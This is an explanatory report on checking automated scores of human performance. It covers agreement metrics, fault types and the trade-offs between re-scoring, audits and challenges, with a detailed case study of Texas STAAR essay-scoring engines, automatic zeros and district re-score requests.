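# Scheduled re-scoring, audits and challenges as checks on automated scores of human performance

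## How automated scores go wrong and how outsiders can check them

Automated scoring uses software to give a person's work or conduct a number, grade or rank. Exam boards use it on essays, employers on job applications, and delivery and ride-hailing platforms on the people who work through them. The program e-rater, which its developers described in 1998, scored essays for the GMAT, a business school admission test. Similar programs later scored essays alongside human raters on the TOEFL and the GRE. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) reports that software scores the Pearson Test of English without a human rater.

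An automated score can decide whether a pupil passes, an applicant gets an interview or a courier keeps an account. The people affected usually cannot inspect the software, but they, or a public body acting for them, can check its output by re-scoring a sample of the work on a schedule, auditing the whole system at intervals or challenging a particular score. Which check helps depends on what has gone wrong. Much of the evidence on this comes from essay scoring, because an essay can be kept unchanged and read by a second person.

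### Learning from scorers who disagree

A scoring engine is the software that produces automated scores, and most engines learn by imitating human scorers. Nesbitt and Quesen describe the usual sequence for high-stakes exams in *Machines Imitating Humans*. Scorers first agree on scores for sample papers that represent each point on the scale. The exam programme then trains more scorers on the scoring guide and has two people score at least some papers to check whether they agree. Developers split hundreds or thousands of human-scored papers into two parts, then train the engine on one part and test it on the other. Once the engine performs as well as the human scorers, it can work alongside them or replace them.

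Older essay-scoring engines measured features such as essay and sentence length. Many newer ones pass the whole text through a language model. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, gave such a model six possible outputs, one for each score from 1 to 6, and trained it on scores humans had given. This kind of training rewards matching the human score, whatever the reason for the match.

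Human scores are uncertain too. Wilkens and colleagues studied 27,683 essays from a French certification exam, each scored by two trained raters on a six-level scale. The raters chose the same level for 14,141 essays, differed by one level on 12,750 and by two on 791. These figures overstate agreement, because the researchers had already dropped essays on which the two raters disagreed and neither matched the candidate's overall level. An engine that matched one rater exactly would therefore disagree with the other on nearly half the essays.

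Test theory deals with this by defining a "true score". *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the expected value of the human ratings of a given answer, which is roughly the average that an endless supply of scorers would produce. Nobody can observe that average, but Wilkens and colleagues got closer than most, with 961 essays that had each been rated by between 9 and 55 people. Two raters drawn at random for each essay matched the pooled level exactly 59% and 65% of the time, and the best single engine matched it 67% of the time. So when an engine and one human disagree about an essay, the human is not necessarily right.

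How accurate an engine appears also depends on the quality of the human scores it is compared with. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 answers whose true scores they knew. The same set of machine scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two inconsistent raters and at 0.86 with the average of two consistent raters.

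Averaging more scorers' ratings cancels only the errors that differ between scorers. If the scorers share a prejudice, it will remain in the average and in the scores of any engine that closely reproduces their ratings. Nesbitt and Quesen concede that comparing machine scores with human scores cannot detect this kind of bias.

### Four kinds of fault

Four faults matter for the choice of check:

- Random error on single cases: the engine puts one essay a point too low and the next a point too high, with no pattern.
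- A shift in the average: the engine scores essays half a point lower, on the whole, than trained people would.
- Unequal error across groups: the engine is accurate for native speakers and a point too low for pupils still learning English.
- Drift: an essay that would have earned a 4 in March earns a 3 in October, after a software update.

"Random" here describes the scatter across cases and doesn't mean that the engine would score the same text differently a second time. One candidate in the French exam typed "è" for "e" throughout, possibly because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could read the text easily, but the engine processed it poorly and presumably would do so again. As *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out, random errors vary when people repeat the labelling, whereas machine errors tend to be consistent, and standard agreement measures are not designed to detect consistent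 errors.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave 12 general-purpose language models a scoring guide and had each score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times. Nine of the models met the usual standard for consistency on a single run. Repetition made the scores more consistent but not more accurate, so running the scoring engine again is no substitute for a re-score by a person.

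In the same experiment, the most lenient model's average score was 30 points above the human reference on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the harshest model's was 189 points below it. But all 12 models correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a buyer comparing correlations would have seen almost no difference between them.

Such a shift does most harm at a cut score, the score at which a result changes category. With the pass mark at 600, one harsh model failed essays that the human reference had passed, and these made up 56% of the whole set. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. Correcting the average left about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the line. (The reference came from practice websites that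 publish one score per essay, so some of those "errors" may belong to the humans.)

Unequal error is harder to establish, because a gap between two groups' scores may reflect a real difference in their work. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, therefore compared the gap in the machine's scores with the gap in human scores for the same answers, taken from a California science test. With about 1,000 or more answers from English learners, they found no significant difference between the two gaps. With only about 200, engines trained on the natural mix of pupils kept the human gap, but an engine trained on equal numbers from each group shrank it from a median of 0.49 points to 0.37. If the human scores are right, that smaller gap is an error in the learners' favour.

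Drift can come from changes to the software. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined moved the average score, the largest by 133 points, enough to make an unchanged year group's writing look much worse. Drift can also come from the people taking the test. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a program that detects memorised template answers. Its developers report that the detection rate fell steadily after release as test takers moved to new templates.

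### Measuring agreement: a worked example

Three measures recur in contracts and technical reports. Exact agreement is the simplest:

Exact agreement = number of answers with identical scores ÷ number of answers

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for agreement by luck and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) × O(i,j)] ÷ [Σ w(i,j) × E(i,j)], where w(i,j) = (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)²

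Here N is the number of points on the scale, and O(i,j) is the number of answers that the human scored i and the machine scored j. E(i,j) is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the number of answers the human scored i, multiplied by the number the machine scored j, divided by the total number of answers. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

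The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures a shift in the average:

SMD = (machine mean − human mean) ÷ √[(machine variance + human variance) ÷ 2]

Some programmes divide by the spread of the human scores alone. Take ten invented answers on a scale of 1 to 4:

| Answer | Human | Machine | Writer learning English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | no |
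| 5 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | yes |

Seven scores match, so exact agreement is 70%.

For QWK, the three mismatches are one point each, so their squared differences add up to 3. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives 100 pairs whose squared differences total 210, so the sum expected by chance for ten answers is 21. The divisor (N − 1)² = 9 is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. QWK is 1 − 3/21, or 0.86.

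The human scores have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.05, and the machine scores have a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 0.96. The square root of the average variance is almost exactly 1, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) is −0.30.

*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives the customary limits as a QWK of at least 0.70 and an SMD between −0.15 and 0.15. Some testing programmes, including Texas's, set their own limits. The invented engine's QWK is well above the minimum, but its SMD is twice the allowed size.

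Suppose the machine had matched the human on every answer except answer 10, which it scored 1. Exact agreement rises to 90%. The SMD stays at −0.30 because the machine's scores happen to have the same mean and variance as before. QWK falls to 0.57 because a three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error. An outsider who receives only one of these three figures can easily misjudge an engine.

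An overall figure can hide errors concentrated in one group, as the last column of the table shows. All three errors in the original table were in the scores of the four English learners. The SMD is about −0.97 for them and zero for everyone else. Ormerod's engine had a milder version of this problem on real essays. Its QWK was 0.86, well above the 0.745 between human raters, and its overall SMD was −0.02, but its SMD for English learners was −0.59. Ormerod called the group results higher than expected but warned that the measure can be unreliable for small groups.

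All three formulas use the human score as the standard. Casabianca and colleagues report a test item on which the machine predicted the estimated true scores poorly, even though its QWK of 0.86 and SMD of 0.01 were both excellent. Detecting this problem requires a sample of answers with two or more human scores each, which is worth asking for whenever an operator offers agreement figures as proof.

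### What each check can catch

Scheduled re-scoring means scoring a sample of work again at set times, whether or not anyone has complained. It works best as a blind re-score, in which the second scorer has not seen the first score. An audit examines the whole scoring system, and the audit interval is the time allowed between audits. A challenge is a request from an affected person or body to review a particular score.

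| Fault | Scheduled re-scoring | Audit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error on single cases | Estimates how common it is; can correct only the sampled cases | Estimates how common it is; corrects no one's score | Can correct the case, if the person notices and asks |
| Shift in the average | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since each person sees one score |
| Unequal error across groups | Only with enough cases from each group | Yes, if the auditor has data on groups | A hint at most, if complaints cluster |
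| Drift | Yes, if repeated often enough | Only after the fact, at the next audit | A late hint |

How well scheduled re-scoring catches drift depends on the sample. One method runs a fixed set of old answers through the engine again, which isolates changes in the software. With 20 essays, this reliably detected four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, though a real programme may need a different number. A fixed set would have missed the new templates, because only the answers had changed. Detecting that kind of change requires people to score a sample of recent work. Their scoring may drift too, so it helps to mix in some old papers with settled scores.

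An audit can examine earlier stages of the scoring process than a re-score can. Wood and colleagues want operators to document how they collected the training answers, how human raters scored them and how human and machine scores combine in the final result. An auditor with those records has some chance of finding a prejudice that the engine shares with its human scorers, whereas a blind re-score by similar people would repeat it.

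Challenges don't come from a representative sample of the people scored, because people have no reason to challenge a score that is too high and may not know when theirs is too low. The share of challenges that succeed is therefore a poor estimate of the share of scores that are wrong. A successful challenge may also correct one score without fixing the cause of the error. The advantage of a challenge is that it starts with the person who knows the work and has something to lose, whom a random sample will probably miss.

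### Four questions about independence

"External" can mean several things, and a check may be external in one respect and internal in the rest. Four questions separate them.

1. Who picks the cases? An operator that chooses its own sample can favour easy ones. An outsider who chooses still needs access to the answers and the engine. Sunkavalli lost one of the 12 models midway, when its provider closed off the old version, and could not run it on the English essays.
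2. Who re-scores them? The operator's own staff may know the first score, or have reasons to defend it. Outside scorers may still share the staff's habits if the same company trained them.
3. Who pays? A checker who depends on the operator for the next contract has a reason to be gentle. If the person challenging a score must pay, some people with good grounds won't ask.
4. Who must act on the result? Wood and colleagues, writing for the testing company ACT, recommend that clients or a third party be able to watch agreement figures during live scoring, and that operators have a policy for retraining an engine when agreement falls. These are recommendations. Unless a contract, regulator or court turns them into a duty, an operator can read a bad result and carry on.

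## Texas: routine human re-scoring of machine-scored exams

Pupils in Texas public schools take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and the state grades schools and districts from A to F largely on the results. The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026 that the state had taken over four school districts since October because of low STAAR scores. In 2023 the Texas Education Agency, which runs the exam, redesigned it to include six to seven times as many written answers. People scored all of them that spring. Since December 2023 a scoring engine has given the first score to every written answer on the English-language version, and people have re-scored about a quarter of them. People still score the whole Spanish-language version.

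The agency adopted the engine to save money. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency expected to spend $15 million to $20 million a year less than full human scoring would cost. It hired about 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, and put the net saving at about $9.8 million.

Human re-scoring is scheduled in every exam round, but the agency and its contractors run every stage, so it provides little outside check. Districts can challenge particular scores through a separate process.

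### From first score to final score

Each reading and writing test has two short questions, worth one or two points, and one essay. A scorer gives the essay 0 to 3 points for its ideas and 0 to 2 for its conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The reported score is the sum of two scorers' points, so a pupil can earn up to 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the process worked that spring ("RLA" stands for reading language arts):

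1. Before the exam, developers trained the engine on answers from earlier field tests that people had scored. For each part of the essay score they built two models, one to imitate the first human scorer and one to imitate the second, and combined the results.
2. During the exam, the engine scored every answer. Fixed rules gave a zero to blank answers, very short ones and a few other kinds, and sent none of these to a person.
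3. The system sent about 10% of the remaining answers, chosen at random, to human scorers.
4. It sent unusual answers to expert scorers. An answer could count as unusual if many of its words were missing from the training answers, or if the two models' scores were more than a point apart.
5. It sent low-confidence answers to human scorers. A separate statistical model estimated how likely the engine's score was to match a human one, and roughly the bottom tenth went to people.
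6. The agency received daily reports on how many answers had gone to people and how well the engine agreed with them.
7. Developers retrained the engine on the first human scores to come back from the random sample. The new version re-scored all the answers, and the system sent any newly flagged ones to people.

The agency calls the last step "in-window" retraining, although it took place a few days after testing closed, according to the same document. If a person had scored an answer, the human score was final.

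The human scorers worked blind, without seeing the engine's score. Two people scored every essay that reached a human, and an expert took over if their scores were more than a point apart. For short answers, a second person scored a quarter of the cases, and an expert settled any difference.

In all, the engine scored 9,690,388 answers, of which 28.2% went to people. That is more than the planned 25%, mainly because the original and retrained versions of the engine each flagged their own low-confidence answers, and the two sets only partly overlapped. The agency's figures give this breakdown:

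| What happened to the answer | Essays | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero under a fixed rule, with no human score | about 10% | about 2% |
| Human score, random sample | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Expert score, unusual answer | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Human score, low confidence | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Engine's score became final | about 61% | about 70% |

Retraining keeps the engine up to date with how pupils write, but it also teaches the engine to score as that spring's scorers do. If they have become harsher since the previous year, the retrained engine will be harsher too, and its scores will agree with theirs as closely as before. The state has some protection against this. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), Texas educators agree on scores for model answers, and scorers must pass a test based on such answers before they start. Supervisors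 also re-read a small share of the work. But the spring 2024 study reports no comparison with old papers whose scores were already settled.

### Why the random sample matters most

In a letter to districts, the Texas Education Agency wrote that about 25% of answers go to human scorers "for various audit purposes". Fewer than half of those answers can be used to estimate how often the engine is wrong overall. The rest are sent because the engine is likely to have trouble scoring them, so including them would make the engine look less accurate than it is.

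The essay in English II, a high school exam, illustrates the size of the distortion. On the random sample, the engine gave the same conventions score as the human scorers 58.8% of the time. On low-confidence essays it did so 27.4% of the time. There were 41,233 essays in the first set and 54,817 in the second, so someone who pooled them would get:

(41,233 × 58.8% + 54,817 × 27.4%) ÷ 96,050 = 40.9%

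The right estimate for essays that got past the fixed rules is still 58.8%. The system draws the random sample before it sorts answers by confidence, so the sample includes hard essays in roughly their true proportion. The sample has more than 41,000 essays, so the margin of error from sampling is under half a percentage point.

Final scores should be somewhat better than that figure suggests, because people replace the engine's low-confidence scores. Low-confidence essays made up about 15% of the English II essays outside the random sample. If their share was the same inside the sample, the engine matched people on about 64% of the other essays there. This rough estimate comes closer to describing the scores that pupils received from the engine alone.

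The random sample corrects very little by itself, since it put a human score on only about one essay in eleven.

### The spring 2024 results

Cambium Assessment, the company that makes the engine, judged it against limits taken from earlier testing research. On short answers, the engine's exact agreement with the final human score could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people, and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) at most 0.10 below. The reported essay score combines two people's scores, so there was no second human total for comparison, and Cambium used the customary minimum QWK of 0.70. For both kinds of answer, the standardized mean difference (SMD) had to be within the customary limit of 0.15 in either direction.

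A limit based on human agreement is looser on questions where human scorers disagree more. On one fourth-grade reading question, two human scorers gave the same score only 67.9% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.68. The scoring engine could have passed with a QWK of 0.58, but it reached 0.74.

All eight essays, one for each grade from 3 to 8 and one each for English I and II, passed on the random sample. The ranges below run from the lowest essay to the highest:

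| Engine compared with people | Random sample | Low-confidence essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, ideas (0–6) | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Exact agreement, conventions (0–4) | 54–61% | 27–44% |
| Two or more points apart, ideas | 7–13% | 10–29% |
| Two or more points apart, conventions | 7–12% | 9–30% |
| QWK, ideas | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| QWK, conventions | 0.81–0.88 | 0.38–0.67 |
| Largest SMD in either direction | 0.10 | 0.41 |

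Even with a QWK as high as 0.87, the machine's ideas score on the fourth-grade essay differed from the human scorers' for half the pupils, usually by one point. A second pair of human scorers would also have differed from the first pair on many essays, but the study can't show how many.

It does compare each model with a single person on the original 0–3 and 0–2 scales. The model trained to imitate the second scorer matched that scorer more often than the two human scorers matched each other, on every essay and for both parts of the score. The totals partly hid errors in the individual models. On the seventh-grade essay, one model scored conventions too high, with an SMD of 0.23, and the other scored them slightly too low, but their combined scores were within the limit.

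Every essay in the random sample had two human scores, so the Texas Education Agency has the data to estimate how well the engine predicts true scores. The study reports neither that estimate nor how many pupils would have crossed a cut score if people had scored everything. Since December 2025, the agency has automatically re-scored an essay when the pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

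#### Student groups

The study gives separate results for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White pupils, pupils from poorer families, and "emergent bilingual" pupils, who are still learning English. On essays, every group's results met the limits, and no group's average SMD was more than 0.04 from zero. The engine scored emergent bilingual pupils, if anything, slightly higher than people did. This gap is much smaller than the one Ormerod found for English learners. The Texas figures are also based on far more writing than most such comparisons, with between about 5,900 and 10,100 emergent bilingual pupils in the random sample for each essay.

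The short answers were a little less even. Of the eight two-point questions, one missed the exact-agreement limit for boys, and one missed it for emergent bilingual pupils.

These results are reassuring, but they can't reveal a bias that the engine shares with its human scorers. The main figures are averages over several questions, so an engine that scored a group too harshly on one essay and too generously on another could look fair, although an appendix breaks the results down by question. There are no results for pupils in special education.

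#### Low-confidence answers

The engine did badly on the essays it flagged as low-confidence, which is expected if the flag works. On average, it scored conventions 0.41 standard deviations too low on English I essays and ideas 0.33 standard deviations too high on fourth-grade essays. Fourteen of the 16 QWK values were below 0.70.

Human scorers also found these essays hard. Exact agreement between two scorers was, on average, 12 percentage points lower than on the random sample, and QWK was 0.27 lower. Having people score such an essay protects the pupil from the engine's worst errors, but the human score is less certain than most.

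#### A short question that passed on the second measure

Developers held back 15% of the retraining answers to test the new engine. On one English II short question, the engine matched the final human score on 77.0% of the held-back answers, while two people matched each other 84.1% of the time, a gap of 7.1 points that was over the limit. On the full random sample the gap was 4.6 points, and according to the agency's summary, all questions passed on that sample.

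The agreement figure for the larger sample is probably inflated, because the sample included the answers used for retraining. For this question, about a fifth of the sample had gone directly into training the engine. The held-back answers were probably easier to score than average, because the retraining set they came from consisted mainly of answers on which two people had agreed. An outsider checking this engine would want results for randomly chosen answers that played no part in training, and the agency could produce them from the scores it already has.

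### Zeros that no person reviews

Six rules gave a pupil zero without sending the answer to a person. They covered answers that

- were blank;
- contained only a refusal such as "I don't know", or no letters or numbers;
- were mainly in Spanish on the English-language test;
- had too few words, which for an essay meant eight or fewer;
- mostly repeated the same text;
- mostly copied the reading passage, the question or the directions (essays only).

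Together they accounted for roughly 320,000 essays and 115,000 short answers. Third-graders were the most affected, with almost 16% of their essays receiving an automatic zero.

The system applied these rules before it drew the random sample. The sample's size supports this, since it was 9.0% of all essays, which is what a 10% draw gives after a tenth of the essays are removed. So an outsider can't use the study's agreement figures to judge whether these zeros were right.

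Most of them probably were, since eight words are too few for much of an essay. The copying rule is more doubtful. It applied when 80% of an essay exactly matched the source text, so up to a fifth could be the pupil's own writing. Human scorers have a stricter test, because their corresponding code is for an essay that "lacks any original writing". The exam asks pupils to use evidence from the text, so a long essay that quoted heavily could trigger the engine's rule and still earn a point or two from a person. A random sample of a few hundred would show how often that happens.

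In its December 2023 account of the process, the Texas Education Agency listed blank, very short and copied answers among those that receive a special code, and wrote that answers with such codes go to trained human scorers. But in the spring 2024 study, only three of the nine codes led to a human score. That number may fall, because the agency is considering whether to stop sending people the answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary. Expert scorers gave zeros to between 97% and 100% of those answers.

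The automatic zeros also bear on a public dispute. The share of pupils who scored zero on the English I essay rose from 25% in spring 2023, when people scored every essay, to 40% in spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025*. The agency says this is because some essay questions are harder than others. The random sample gives this explanation some support, because people gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did on each of the eight essays. In English I, people gave zero for ideas 32% of the time and the engine 28%.

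A pupil with zero for ideas also gets zero for conventions, so it is possible to estimate the share of zeros if people had scored every English I essay that got past the rules. The rules gave zero to 12.4% of essays. People would have given zero to about 32% of the other 87.6%, or 28% of all essays, for a total of about 40%. On these figures, the engine's judgment of ordinary essays did not cause the rise in zeros. The estimate can't rule out that the rules contributed, because no person scored the essays they removed.

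### How independent the check is

Case selection is the most independent part of the Texas process. The sample is random, so neither the agency nor its contractors can fill it with easy essays. However, answers that receive automatic zeros never enter the sample, and the agency defined the rules for those zeros using data about the engine's performance.

The re-scorers don't see the engine's score for an essay, so they score it independently of the engine. They are not independent of the programme, however, because Cambium and Pearson, another testing company, carried out the scoring under the direction of agency staff, and Pearson supplied data on the human scores. The engine was trained on scores from these same people, so close agreement is partly a result of the design.

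The agency pays for both the engine and the people who check it. It adopted the engine to save money, and each additional human score reduces that saving, so it has a reason to keep the sample small.

The agency also decides what to do about a bad result. It told The Austin Chronicle that if an engine fails to match human scoring well enough, the agency pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and re-scores all the affected answers. This is a strong remedy, but the study does not mention any outside body that received the daily reports or could have ordered a pause.

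Cambium wrote the spring 2024 study under the agency's direction and concluded that the scoring was "accurate, reliable, and fair". An outsider has reason to discount that conclusion, but not the tables, which are detailed enough to show three facts unfavorable to the company: the unreviewed zeros, the overlap with the training data, and the short question that failed its first test.

House Bill 5282, put before the Texas Legislature in 2025, would have made the checks on machine scoring more independent by requiring an entity with no ties to the agency or the engine's developer to evaluate the engine. The bill would have allowed machine scoring of written answers only if the engine met several conditions, including training on samples that represented poorer pupils, emergent bilingual pupils and those in special education. A 2015 law had required an independent study of the validity and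 reliability of STAAR for grades 3 to 8, but that was eight years before the engine was introduced.

Regular publication would also help. In July 2026, the studies listed on the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page included a trial of the method on spring 2023 answers and the spring 2024 study, but no later edition. The age of the figures matters more than it would for fixed software, because the state usually releases its exam questions after using them and developers train separate models for each new question. The 2024 results therefore describe models that scored one spring's questions. They are evidence that the method can work, but little evidence of how well it worked in 2025 or 2026.

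David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told the newspaper that his biggest worry about such systems over time was monitoring: "People stop checking." Texas continues human re-scoring, so the agency should have new agreement figures from every exam round. Without access to those figures, outsiders have to take the agency's word that the engine still performs as it did in 2024.

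### The annual review of short typed answers

Each year the agency also reviews the automated scores for "text entry" answers, which are numbers, words or phrases that pupils type in response to some reading questions. The state scores these answers by rules about what to accept. In September 2026, the agency gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils in grades 6 to 8 and English I after the review. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reported that this was about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The essay engine did not score any of these answers, so the corrections are not evidence about its accuracy.

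The method relies on many pupils typing the same short answers. Texas Education Agency specialists and the exam contractor look at every distinct entry and decide whether it shows the required understanding. An agency spokesperson gave the example of "ferst" for "first". The agency's slides include a question about point of view for which reviewers accepted "limited", because "third-person limited" is another name for the expected answer. Once reviewers accept an entry, every pupil who typed it can get credit, including pupils whose schools would never have asked for a re-score. Reviewers can't do the same for essays, because almost every essay is different.

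Small changes to pupils' scores raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. A middle school in Galveston that had earned a D rose six points to 75, and the Southwest district, near San Antonio, moved from 79 to 80, which raised its rating to a B. The agency updated the ratings without requiring districts to appeal.

In 2026 the Texas Education Agency announced the new scores three weeks after it had published preliminary school ratings, although its slides from 2023 had placed the review of typed entries before final scoring. The agency lowered no pupil's score, as The Texas Tribune noted, so wrong answers that the rules had accepted kept their credit. The 1.7% therefore counts only the exams that reviewers found had been scored too low, and the total share with a wrong score could be higher.

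## Texas: school districts that paid for human re-scores

The annual review of typed answers doesn't cover essays, so if a pupil's essay score looks wrong, someone has to request a re-score. Parents and districts choose these cases, unlike those in the state's routine sample. The state still provides the second score, and it charges for the re-score unless the score goes up.

### How a district asks

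Both parents and school districts can dispute a score, but requests go through the district, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, part of its manual for district testing coordinators. Coordinators are to file requests online during the "data verification window", when districts check and correct their results. A request can cover essays or short answers and must include a purchase order number so that the agency can send a bill.

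For the December 2025 exams, districts could request re-scores from 15 to 29 January 2026. In the main spring round, districts see results in June and the scores become final in July. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026) explained that the June high school scores were preliminary so that districts had time to ask for re-scores.

A person then scores the answer again. If the score rises, the pupil gets the higher score and the district pays nothing. If it doesn't, the district pays $50. The agency never lowers a score after a challenge. The manual does not specify whether the re-scorer sees the first score.

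A higher score can change what happens to a pupil. STAAR results fall into four performance levels, and the lowest is a fail. The Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that pupils who fail must receive extra instruction, and that most pupils must pass five high school exams to graduate. In 2025, the district challenged the scores of 59 pupils at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas. Twenty-two of the scores rose, and seven pupils went from failing to passing. Some of the seven avoided a remedial English class, and another could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

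### How many scores rose

The Dallas, Alpine and statewide figures below come from The Dallas Morning News. Arlington's are from two of the district's own announcements, Arlington ISD (2025) and Arlington ISD (2026). ("ISD" stands for independent school district.)

| Who asked | Year | Re-scores requested | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2024 | more than 4,600 | about 43% |
| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
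| Dallas, third grade only | 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district | 2025 | 79 | about 37% |
| Arlington | 2025 | 4,370 | 21% |
| Arlington | 2026 | 3,268 | 22% |
| All of Texas | 2025 | about 21,600 | 28% when reported |
| All of Texas, third grade only | 2025 | not reported | about 70% |

The statewide rate may have ended up higher than 28%. About 6,200 scores had changed when the newspaper published its story in July 2025, but the agency was still reviewing requests, and the total of 21,600 requests seems to include unfinished ones. The fall in Dallas from 43% to 35% is also hard to interpret because the newspaper counted answers in 2024 and tests in 2025, and one test can contain several written answers.

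### Why these rates do not measure the engine's errors

Suppose the machine and a human re-scorer disagree on 40% of essays, and the human is as likely to give a lower score as a higher one. On average, then, the machine is neither harsh nor generous. If the state re-scored 1,000 randomly chosen essays, the results would be:

| Human re-score | Essays | Outcome under the Texas rule |
|---|---|---|
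| Same as the machine's score | 600 | No change |
| Higher | 200 | Score rises |
| Lower | 200 | No change |

So 200 of the scores, or 20%, would rise. The district would hear about these increases but not about the 200 lower scores, so it might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the machine was too harsh.

The assumed disagreement of 40% is, if anything, low for Texas essays. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine and human scorers gave different scores for ideas on 41% to 51% of essays, depending on the grade, though their average scores were close. At those rates, random re-scoring would have raised between a fifth and a quarter of the scores for ideas, and a pupil can also gain points for conventions or on a short answer. Arlington's 21% and 22% are therefore no higher than you might expect if the engine were unbiased and the essays were chosen at random.

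But districts don't choose at random, and the $50 at stake gives them a reason not to. An agency official told Michelle Rinehart, Alpine's superintendent, that districts typically submit only tests with a reasonable chance of a change. Suppose teachers in the invented example first read all 1,000 essays, then submit 60% of those the re-scorer would raise, 25% of those the re-scorer would leave unchanged and 10% of those the re-scorer would lower. That makes 120 + 150 + 20 = 290 requests, of which 120, or 41%, succeed. Teachers with only a moderate ability to spot promising cases could get a success rate close to Dallas's, even if the engine had no bias.

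Arlington seems to have chosen differently, looking mainly for pupils just below a cut score. Its superintendent, Matt Smith, said in CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* that many of the pupils were "in a marginal range". Of the 935 pupils whose scores rose in 2025, 616 moved up a performance level. Choosing pupils near a cut score makes a raised score more likely to move them up a level, but doesn't make their scores much more likely to rise, which may explain why Arlington's success rate is lower than Dallas's.

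The agency told Rinehart that districts had requested re-scores of both human-scored and machine-scored answers. When a re-score raises a human-assigned score, one person has disagreed with another. The published totals combine both kinds of answer, so they don't show the success rate for each. Even separate rates would need careful interpretation, because the state sends many of the hardest essays to human scorers.

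The agency stresses that the increases are a small share of all tests. Pupils took more than 3 million reading tests that school year, so 6,200 increases are about 0.2% of the total. This percentage isn't an error rate, because 99% of the tests were never challenged.

### The third-grade results

Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked about the 2025 re-scores, "What happened in third grade?" The explanation above doesn't easily account for an 85% success rate.

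If scores rose on 85% of about 450 third-grade tests, then they rose on only about 30% of the district's other 4,970. Chance can't explain a gap that large across hundreds of tests. Better selection could, but it would have to be remarkably good. Suppose a random re-score would raise the score of one essay in four. To reach 85%, the district would have to be 17 times as likely to submit an essay whose score would rise as one whose score wouldn't. To reach 30% in the other grades, it would need to be only 1.3 times as likely. Staff may have used a different method for third grade, but it probably wasn't that much better. The statewide third-grade rate of about 70% also suggests that the cause was not specific to Dallas.

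In nearly 40% of the Dallas third-grade cases, the score rose by four points or more on the ten-point essay scale. In the 2024 random sample, by contrast, the engine's and human scorers' scores for ideas differed by two or more points on at most 13% of essays.

Dallas's high success rate and large gains would be easier to understand if it submitted mostly essays that had scored zero. A zero can't go lower, so any change is an increase. The large gains may be partly due to the rule that a zero for ideas means a zero for conventions too. Under that rule, a small change of opinion about whether an essay deserves any points can raise its total from zero to four, if two scorers each give it one point for ideas and one for conventions.

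But the re-scorers would still have had to disagree with most of those zeros. The engine may have scored the 2025 third-grade essay too harshly, or the fixed rules may have given automatic zeros to essays that deserved some credit. The re-scorers may also have been more generous than the people whose scores trained the engine. In 2024 the engine gave zero for ideas less often than people did, but the 2025 essay had a newly trained model, which could have behaved differently.

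The agency could narrow this down using the random sample it already takes in every exam round. If human scorers gave the sampled 2025 third-grade essays much higher scores than the engine did, the engine scored too low. If the averages were close, the more likely causes would be the automatic zeros, which never enter that sample, or the re-scorers. The question still matters because zeros remain common in third grade. According to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, published by the Texas teachers' association ATPE, about half of third-graders scored zero on the 2026 essay and none scored nine or ten.

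### The districts' case and the appeals court

After the second year of re-scores, Elizalde told The Dallas Morning News, "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." She wanted changes that would give families and districts confidence in machine scoring, but she did not want to abandon it.

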